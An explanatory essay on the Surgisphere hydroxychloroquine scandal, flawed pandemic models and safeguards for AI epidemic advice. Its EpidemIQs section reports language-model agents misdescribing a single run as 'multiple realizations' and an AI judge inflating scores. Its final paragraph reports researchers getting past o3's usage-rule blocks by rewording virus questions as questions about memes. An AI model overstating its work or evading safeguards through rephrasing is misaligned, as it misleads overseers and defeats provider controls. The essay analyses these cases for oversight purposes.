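On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. It linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had been promoting for COVID-19, to dangerous heart rhythms and more deaths. The data came from a US company called Surgisphere.

*COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) describes what followed. On the day of publication, the UK's drug regulator raised concerns with the investigators of RECOVERY, a very large British trial that was testing hydroxychloroquine. The next day, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, which was recruiting in more than 400 hospitals. France, Italy and Australia stopped new patients from joining trials of the drug, withdrew permission to use it outside trials, or did both. On 28 May, 120 researchers wrote to the *Lancet*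 with doubts about the data.

Three of the paper's four authors then arranged an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. In Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide*, they said they could no longer vouch for the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had retracted another Surgisphere paper the day before. That notice, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020), *Retraction*, cited lack of access to the raw data. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment*, a review of the drug's pharmacology, calls the *Lancet* data "almost certainly fabricated". According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the company's database was also used for an April preprint in which 0.7% of patients given ivermectin, another cheap drug, died, compared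 with 18.6% of the rest.

Speed clearly affected the regulators' response, since they acted within a day or two on data that nobody outside the company had checked. It is less clear that a slower review would have stopped the paper from being published. Reviewers seldom see raw data, however long a review takes, and *Global academic response to COVID‐19* found that only 26% of early COVID-19 papers gave any way to access theirs. The figure was 18% for papers on MERS, which were not published in a comparable rush.

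The pause did lasting damage to COPCOV, a trial of whether hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine could prevent COVID-19. Winters and Schilling (2025), in *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials*, report that the trial shut down in the UK for a month, and that regulators or ethics committees in more than half the countries it applied to kept citing the retracted paper's safety concerns over the next two years. The trial enrolled 4,652 of a planned 40,000 participants. Schilling, Mukaka and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for the prevention of COVID-19 (COPCOV)*, found symptomatic COVID-19 in 10.3% of people who took one of the drugs and 12.2% of those who took a placebo. The difference could be a modest benefit or chance, and a trial of the planned size would have been much more likely to show which.

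### Fast work that was sound, and the cost of waiting

The RECOVERY trial shows that quick research can also be good. It launched on 19 March 2020, two days after approval. By 13 May it had assigned 1,387 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 2,813 to usual care, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. When the *Lancet* paper appeared, the committee could look at deaths among the trial's own randomised patients, and within two days it advised the trial to carry on. On 5 June, eleven weeks after the launch, the investigators stopped giving the drug to new patients because it had not reduced deaths.

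At the usual pace of 110 days from submission to acceptance, useful results would often have come too late. A paper submitted on 16 March 2020 would have been accepted on 4 July, when the UK's first wave was over. If acceptance had taken 13 days, the paper would have been accepted on 29 March.

Approvals can take as long as peer review. First decisions on the COPCOV trial took a median of 104 days across countries, and only the UK and Thailand approved it in time for the earliest waves. Schilling helped run the trial, so this account comes partly from an interested party. Winters and Schilling cite a similar finding from the 2009 influenza pandemic, when a French trial could have started a month earlier, in time for the peak, if the reviewing bodies had assessed it at the same time instead of one after another. Changes like that save weeks without removing any checks. The consortium behind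 the 4C Mortality Score also saved time by agreeing its protocol before an epidemic began.

### Incentives that predate the emergency

Convenience, as well as urgency, gave researchers a reason to build poor models quickly. A computer scientist could download labelled X-rays for free, train a standard network on them and write a paper without recruiting a patient or talking to a radiologist. Nobody seems to have measured how much convenience, rather than a wish to help, drew people into the field. This matters for the argument about haste because a team that chose a dataset for convenience might well have chosen the same one with an extra year.

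The credit researchers get for new models is another likely influence. In the 152 studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed, researchers developed 1,429 models and validated 219. None of the papers solely tested someone else's model. These counts are consistent with journals and universities rewarding new models more than careful checks of old ones, but they can't show why researchers made these choices. The pandemic doesn't seem to have made the imbalance worse. The final BMJ review included 225 validations alongside its 381 new prognostic models.

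## Safeguards for AI advice in emergencies

Researchers already have ways to prevent or catch most of the failures that spoiled pandemic models. In an emergency, the usefulness of these safeguards depends on how long each one takes and whether someone can do the slow part beforehand. Most were designed for fixed models built by human teams, so it is unclear how well they work for AI systems that write their own analyses.

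### Saved data and locked predictions

Testing a forecasting model on figures that were corrected later can make it look better than it would have been live, as Bracher and Funk found with Google's system. To prevent this, a health agency can keep a dated copy of every version of the data it publishes. Forecasters can file their predictions before the outcome is known, somewhere they can't edit them afterwards. A team that has to keep a forecast confidential can publish its hash instead, a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters even one number.

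Saving a copy takes a computer seconds, and filing a forecast takes minutes. Scoring takes longer because a four-week forecast takes at least four weeks to check, but officials can use it in the meantime. An agency can't recreate a copy it never saved, so it has to start saving copies before anyone needs them.

Good evidence supports locking forecasts before outcomes are known. The forecast hubs used locked forecasts to discover that most models were overconfident and that case forecasts failed during surges. Locking does not help evaluate scenarios that never happen or estimates of what a past lockdown achieved.

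A team using a language model also has to record the model's version, the full prompt and the training cutoff date. Only a live test, run before the outcome is known, ensures that the outcome was not in the training text.

### Silent running

External validation can catch overfitting and shortcuts that don't work at the new site. In a silent run, a hospital connects the model to its own records and uses it to score real patients, but hides the scores from staff until someone has compared them with what happened. Unlike validation on a tidy research dataset, this also tests the installation. QCovid's equations had passed their tests, but the national system handled gestational diabetes and missing data differently. A silent run could have shown that before any letters went out.

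Hiding the scores also prevents staff from distorting the evidence by acting on them. The best pandemic example is Michigan's study of the Epic index, which was possible only because the hospital had been calculating the score in the background since 2018.

How long validation takes depends on how quickly outcomes accumulate. A common rule of thumb is that a validation needs at least 100 patients who had the event the model predicts. Michigan, working alone, took about three months to reach that number, which was the whole first wave. Ten similar hospitals pooling their results could have reached it in a week or two, plus the time for patients to recover or deteriorate.

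A one-off decision offers no chance to try a model on earlier cases. Ofqual could not try its grading model on earlier students because it had no teachers' rankings for them.

### Checklists

Poor reporting prevents outsiders from finding the other faults. Reviewers of the COVID-19 imaging models rejected 258 papers because the methods weren't documented well enough to repeat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report about any clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Authors should supply the full model so that others can run it, which most makers of COVID-19 prognostic models did not do. They should also describe how the test data differ from the training data and explain how to handle missing information once the model is in use. QCovid's national version went wrong in how it handled missing information.

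But authors can satisfy the checklist's items on protocols and registration by stating that they had neither. Collins and colleagues say the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, so an honest account of a bad study could meet every item.

Reviewers can judge quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the 2019 version used on the COVID-19 models. It has 16 questions on how a team developed a model and 18 on how a team evaluated it. Separating the two makes sense because a poorly developed model can later get a sound test, as Xie's did. The tool's definition of data leakage covers only development data that get into the evaluation. Read literally, that includes duplicate X-rays but not a hospital's markings or figures that officials later corrected. Reviewers would have to catch those through the questions on participants, data sources and predictors.

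Both tools are for healthcare, but *REFORMS* (2024) could also cover systems such as Ofqual's. It is a set of 32 questions agreed by 19 researchers from computer science, the social sciences, biomedicine and other fields. The project began from the observation that machine learning often fails in similar ways across sciences.

Agreeing on a checklist takes years, although filling one in takes only hours. The TRIPOD+AI group announced its project in April 2019, before the pandemic, and published its checklist in April 2024, after the acute phase had ended. In between, it ran two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 respondents, and held a consensus meeting.

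There is little evidence that checklists improve the work itself. The original TRIPOD appeared in 2015, but *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* still concluded that reporting in cancer research had to improve. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) offers a way to score how fully a paper follows the new checklist and suggests that this will encourage better reporting, but that has not yet been shown. The most direct test comes from animal research, where a trial involving the journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned more than 1,600 submitted papers either to normal handling or to a process that required authors to complete a reporting checklist. No published paper in either group complied fully, so asking authors to fill in a form evidently achieves little unless someone checks the answers.

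Checking is laborious, and reviewers are still working out how to do it with the new tools. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the 2019 tool because many of its studies didn't report details such as safeguards against leakage, so the new one would mostly have measured missing information. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* used PROBAST+AI but kept the old strict rule that one bad domain makes the overall rating bad. For *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT found the relevant passages and suggested ratings, then two people reviewed every rating and made the final judgement. Such help could matter in an emergency, when papers appear faster than people can review them. However, reviewers may drift towards a suggested rating, so someone should compare their results with those of reviewers who haven't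 seen the suggestions.

### Open code and a second team

When a second team can run the original code on the original data, it can find programming errors and see how much the results depend on particular choices. In the pandemic examples, these checks came too late to help. Outsiders took about three months to reproduce Report 9's results, and most of a year to test CovidSim's assumptions or get StopptCOVID's data.

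Much of this delay was avoidable. A team can write its code in a public repository from the first day, though this brings some embarrassment and perhaps a few hours of tidying a week. Patient records are harder to share because outsiders need approval and a secure computer system to work on them, which can take months to arrange. Contracts for commercial data and models need to guarantee access, which Surgisphere's auditors did not have.

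A second team can start before an outbreak, when no real data exist. It could use an injection-recovery test, like the one on the German methods, to learn which methods miss an effect planted in a simulated epidemic.

### Randomised trials of public measures

Re-analysis can't remove confounding when people change their behaviour in the same week as the law changes. Randomisation avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the measure. Two trials show that randomisation was feasible during the pandemic.

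In Bangladesh, a team led by Jason Abaluck and Mushfiq Mobarak of Yale randomly chose which of 600 villages, with about 340,000 adults, would receive free masks and a campaign to encourage their use. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test were about 9% lower in the villages that received the masks and campaign, with a range from no effect to an 18% reduction. This estimates the effect of promoting masks, and more than half of people in those villages still didn't wear one. Villagers also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they reported symptoms.

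In spring 2021, a trial in 201 secondary schools and colleges in England compared two policies for pupils who had been in contact with a case. In half of them, these pupils had to isolate at home for ten days, as the rules then required. In the others, they could keep coming to school if they tested negative every day for a week. After ten weeks, both groups had symptomatic infection rates of roughly 60 per 100,000 people per week. Researchers had struggled to answer this kind of question with observational studies of school policy.

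Governments reopened in stages after the lockdown of March 2020 and could have chosen the order by lot, though they could not have randomised the lockdown itself. Suppose 40 districts are due to reopen their schools over four weeks, ten at a time. If the first ten are chosen at random, comparing them with the other 30 gives a fair estimate of the effect of reopening during the first week, and all 40 still reopen on schedule. People who catch the virus in one district and take it to another would still distort the estimate, and a week is short compared with the delay from infection to hospital. Longer gaps between the stages would help, but they would delay some reopenings.

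Hospitals can test AI advice by randomly choosing the wards on which staff see the AI's score. Getting approval is the slow part, as it was for the COPCOV drug trial.

### A rule for stopping

Even a well-tested model can fail when the disease, the patients or people's behaviour changes. Officials who have publicly relied on a model have reasons to keep defending it, so they should decide before they use it what evidence would make them stop using it.

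Suppose an agency checks a model's last 20 forecasts. About two outcomes should fall outside the model's 90% ranges, and the agency agrees to stop using the model if five or more do. If the ranges are accurate and the misses are independent, any one check has a 4% chance of stopping the model. If the ranges actually contain 60% of outcomes, the chance is 95%. In practice, a new wave makes forecasts for many places miss together, so false alarms would happen more than 4% of the time.

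The CDC kept publishing case forecasts for 13 months after they failed badly in November 2020. Any reasonable accuracy threshold would have paused them that month, but pausing them would have left officials without a forecast in the middle of a surge, so a stopping rule has to include a substitute forecast. For cases, the hub's naive baseline would have been a sensible one.

Someone also needs to look for the patients a clinical model misses, because they set off no alert. Each week, a hospital could review the patients who deteriorated and count how many the model had flagged. The people who built a model, or who recommended it to ministers, shouldn't be the only ones who can decide that it has failed. The RECOVERY trial's data monitoring committee is a useful precedent because its members did not run the trial.

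### An epidemic study for $1.57

*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language model agents that turns a question about an epidemic into a finished paper. The agents search the literature, choose a disease model and a network of contacts, write and run the simulations, analyse the results and draft the text. A study cost $1.57 on average and took about 20 minutes, compared with an estimated 38 hours for a person. At that price, it would cost about $650 to produce 412 studies, the number in the final BMJ review. Samaei and colleagues worry that cheap papers could overwhelm the people who check them.

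The system answered five questions, with 20 runs on each. Human experts judged the conclusion correct, and supported by the simulations, in 79% of runs. The rate was about 90% on the two easiest questions and 65% on one for which the system lacked the right tools, so it could answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A single language model with the same tools succeeded in only about a quarter of runs. The tests used models from the first half of 2025. Current models would probably do better, so the success rates matter less now than how the errors escaped notice.

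In one run, an agent wrote its own simulation and updated people's states in the wrong order, so the first infected people recovered too early and the simulated outbreak was too small. A second agent noticed that the result disagreed with theory but wrongly attributed the difference to changing contacts, and the error remained. Samaei and colleagues point out that officials who trusted such a result might lift restrictions too soon.

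One error seems to have got past the human experts too. The question describes a network in which R is 4 and people have three contacts on average, and asks what share of the population needs vaccinating if only people with exactly ten contacts get the vaccine. Infection reaches people in proportion to their contacts, and someone with ten contacts who catches it from one can pass it to nine. Vaccinating a share f of the population, all with ten contacts, therefore lowers R by:

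f × (10/3) × 9 = 30f

Bringing R down from 4 to 1 requires vaccinating a fraction f of 10%. Samaei and colleagues give 11.25% as the system's successful answer. That figure comes from averaging over only the unvaccinated people and forgetting that some of their contacts are now immune. Vaccinating 11.25% would also stop the outbreak, so simulations at levels well above and well below it would seem to confirm the answer, and only redoing the algebra exposes the mistake.

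AI reviewers were a poor substitute for human ones. For papers by the single language models, human reviewers gave average scores of 5.1 and 5.7 out of 10, while an AI judge using the same criteria gave about 8.0 and 8.4. The judge was given only the finished text, while the human reviewers could also open the scripts, where they found that one paper's "multiple realizations" of a random simulation were a single run with no randomness.

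Open code is at least as important for AI analysts as for human ones, and it is easier to arrange because the system already saves its scripts. Repeating the analysis is also easy and would show how much the answer varies, but agreement between runs can mislead. On the vaccination question, the single models consistently assumed a kind of network in which hardly anyone has ten contacts, and none of their runs found the right threshold. An official who asked for ten runs as a check would have received ten wrong answers with the same cause. Testing the system on artificial data with a known answer is a better check, because it can catch an error that all the runs share.

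### AI systems that warn and summarise

EpiGuard, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, monitors official data from China, the US, Europe and elsewhere and issues warnings for more than 50 diseases. It chooses its method according to how much data it has (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, *EpiGuard*, 2026). When there is plenty, it tests more than 30 forecasting models on the latest four weeks of data and uses the one with the smallest error. When there is little or none, a language model reads the available reports and sets the risk level itself.

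EpiGuard's forecasts had 9.68% less error than the next best system's on five Chinese data series and 14.04% less on ten US ones, averaged over two measures of error. It isn't clear that the gain comes from choosing between models, because one ready-made model, Toto 2.0, did slightly better than EpiGuard on the Chinese data when used every time. Four weeks is a short period for comparing 30 models, so the winner may just have been lucky.

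The test was also retrospective. Wei and colleagues split the data by date, but they don't report using the figures available each week at the time, and the CDC marks the US data as provisional. All the systems presumably received the same figures, so the comparison is fairer than Google's, but the errors may be larger in live use.

When data are plentiful, EpiGuard warns that the situation is "critical" if the latest figure is in the top tenth of past figures, or if the forecast exceeds the highest figure on record. For a disease whose pattern doesn't change from year to year, the first condition alone is met in about one week in ten, so about five of 50 such diseases would be rated critical in an average week, even with nothing unusual happening. Wei and colleagues give one example, an outbreak of the intestinal disease cyclosporiasis, in which the forecast rose before the official notice.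 They don't report how many warnings were false or how many outbreaks the system missed. They also don't test the risk levels that the language model sets when data are scarce, as they are at the start of a pandemic.

EpiGuard also saves the procedures from successful tasks and reuses them. A task counts as successful if it finishes and its report passes automatic checks on format and content, whether or not the forecast comes true, so a flawed procedure could become the standard one. To address this, operators could publish every warning with its date and score it later, which would take little extra work because the system already runs on a schedule. Once a system changes itself, its earlier validation no longer covers it, so operators need to keep a fixed version in use and run each new version alongside it, without issuing its warnings, before switching.

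AI has also been tested on the more modest task of summarising information. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports that in exploratory research, AI brought together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The centre, the European Commission's science service, doesn't think such tools should be used in real surveillance without human oversight. Its technical report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, recommends using several language models together to extract the facts, and lists invented information and slow updating of knowledge among the remaining problems.

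Suppose three models each get 10% of facts wrong, and a system accepts whatever at least two agree on. If their errors are independent, fewer than 3% of the accepted facts are wrong. If all three make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the figure stays at 10%. The centre's approach therefore needs checking against people's work. Wu (2026) did this for EpiGator, a system that groups news articles by outbreak and summarises them, by comparing its output with reports by medical specialists.

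Summaries are also more useful when they link each claim to its source. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses prompts that instruct the model to base every descriptive claim on the evidence supplied, and to state what the dataset contained at that point and what was missing. A model may not follow these instructions, but an official can check a claim much faster when it is linked to its source.

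The largest new project, PANDAI, includes some of these safeguards in its plans from the start. The University of Oxford leads the three-year project with the World Health Organization as a partner, and the EU is providing €8 million, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *€8 million Horizon Europe grant to launch next-generation initiative* (2026). The team will build an AI model on data about disease, climate, travel and virus genetics. They plan to validate the platform in several countries on mosquito-borne viruses, respiratory viruses and mpox, which spreads by direct contact. This would be a much more demanding external validation than most COVID-19 models had. Success in these tests still wouldn't show that the platform would work on an unknown disease, although the team hopes that covering three routes of transmission will help.

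PANDAI will also let officials simulate measures such as local lockdowns before trying them. As with the lockdown models, good forecasts won't show that these simulations are right. Randomised trials of those measures, where they exist, would be the best check.

### Whether officials would catch a mistake

*LLMs in Public Health* describes language models as promising tools for public health, where authorities must decide when to declare an outbreak and how to allocate scarce vaccines. An error in a model's advice may do little harm if officials treat the advice as one opinion among several, but if they defer to it, they no longer provide real oversight.

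The best experiments on officials predate this kind of system. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This result is reassuring, but the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, when Dutch officials had good reason to be wary. The participants also weren't working in an emergency, and the algorithm gave them a prediction rather than a long, fluent argument.

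EpidemIQs suggests that fluent argument is the greater danger, since its reviewers found well-written conclusions that the system's own simulations didn't support. Those reviewers were network specialists with time to read the code, whereas a minister's adviser in an emergency would have neither the expertise nor the time. Between emergencies, a health department could test its staff by giving them AI briefings with planted errors and a deadline, then comparing how many errors they catch with how many they catch in briefings by colleagues.

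Reviewers also have to keep up with the number of studies AI produces. A system that needs 20 minutes per study can produce 72 in a day. If a careful check takes four hours, one specialist can check only two in an eight-hour day. Officials would therefore have to choose which studies to check, probably by requesting fewer and settling the questions in advance.

### What emergency exemptions waive

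Under Article 46 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority can allow a high-risk AI system to be used before it has completed its conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The authority needs an exceptional reason, such as protecting life and health, and the permission lasts only for a limited period while the assessment continues.

The exemption changes the order of the steps more than it relaxes the standards. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and it must inform the European Commission and the other member states. In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies can start using a system and apply for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

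Article 46 doesn't cover AI in medical devices, which have their own emergency exemption under EU device law. It probably wouldn't matter for most epidemic forecasting either, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use but not forecasting. A forecast that leads to a national lockdown could therefore face fewer legal checks than a program that sorts patients in one emergency department. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as triage.

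The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waived more. In April 2020 it said it did not intend to object if makers of already cleared imaging systems and image-analysis software made certain changes without applying for clearance again. The policy covered only changes that did not create an undue risk, and the FDA still expected makers to test them and describe them in the labelling. The policy ended in November 2023, 180 days after the US public health emergency did, and makers who wanted to keep selling the changed products had to go through the normal process.

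The FDA gave up its own review of the evidence before use. That may be a small loss for a new cable or a portable scanner, but it could be a large one for software that reads X-rays, because the maker's own tests may not reveal that the software relies on shortcuts. In return for an exemption, the regulator could, for example, require the maker to run the software for a week at two unfamiliar hospitals, without showing its output to clinicians, and submit the results.

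### When checking costs too much

One objection to having experts check AI advice is that people die while they do it. If infections double every 3.8 days, they increase about 13-fold during a two-week delay. Ferguson similarly argued that best-efforts modelling was better than none.

Whether to check a model before using it depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how long people will use it. Suppose a good triage program saves ten patients a week, a faulty one leads to five extra deaths a week, and the two are equally likely. Using the program at once saves an average of 2.5 patients a week. A two-week check that catches every faulty program saves nobody during those two weeks, but an average of five patients a week afterwards, because only good programs are then used. After four weeks, both policies have saved the same number on average. Using the program at once is therefore better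 in a three-week surge, but checking first saves many more people in a three-month one.

This calculation favours less checking when the alternative is to do nothing, and more when an older method already works. Hospitals had the NEWS early warning score, and governments could act on rising hospital admissions without a model. The calculation also assumes that checking delays action, but most checks don't have to.

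| Safeguard | What people can prepare | What has to wait for the emergency | Delay before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved data and locked predictions | Archive, file format and scoring rule | Saving and filing each week | Minutes |
| Silent running | Data connections and agreements between hospitals | Outcomes of patients with the new disease | One or two weeks if hospitals pool results, months if they don't |
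| Checklists | The questions, and people trained to check the answers | Completing and checking the form | Hours to days |
| Independent re-analysis | Contracts, secure access, artificial test data and a second team | Running the analysis on real data | None if it runs alongside use |
| Randomised trials | Protocol, approvals and a method of drawing lots | Recruiting people and waiting for results | Little if the measure comes in stages anyway |
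| Stopping rule | Threshold, substitute and the person who decides | Collecting the results | None |

A government can't collect data on a new disease before it appears or know in advance how frightened people will behave, so the first weeks will always involve guesswork about both. It can still practise on influenza every winter, which would test the archive, the data connections and the people, though not the model.

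Preparing to use an AI system also includes getting permission to use it. When Samaei and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, their questions about viruses, the provider's usage rules stopped most of the runs, and fewer than 30% finished. The team avoided the blocks by rewriting the questions to be about the spread of internet memes. They suggest giving vetted researchers access to capable models for such work. A health agency should arrange this access before an outbreak, because otherwise the provider's rules may block its questions, even on a model it has already tested.
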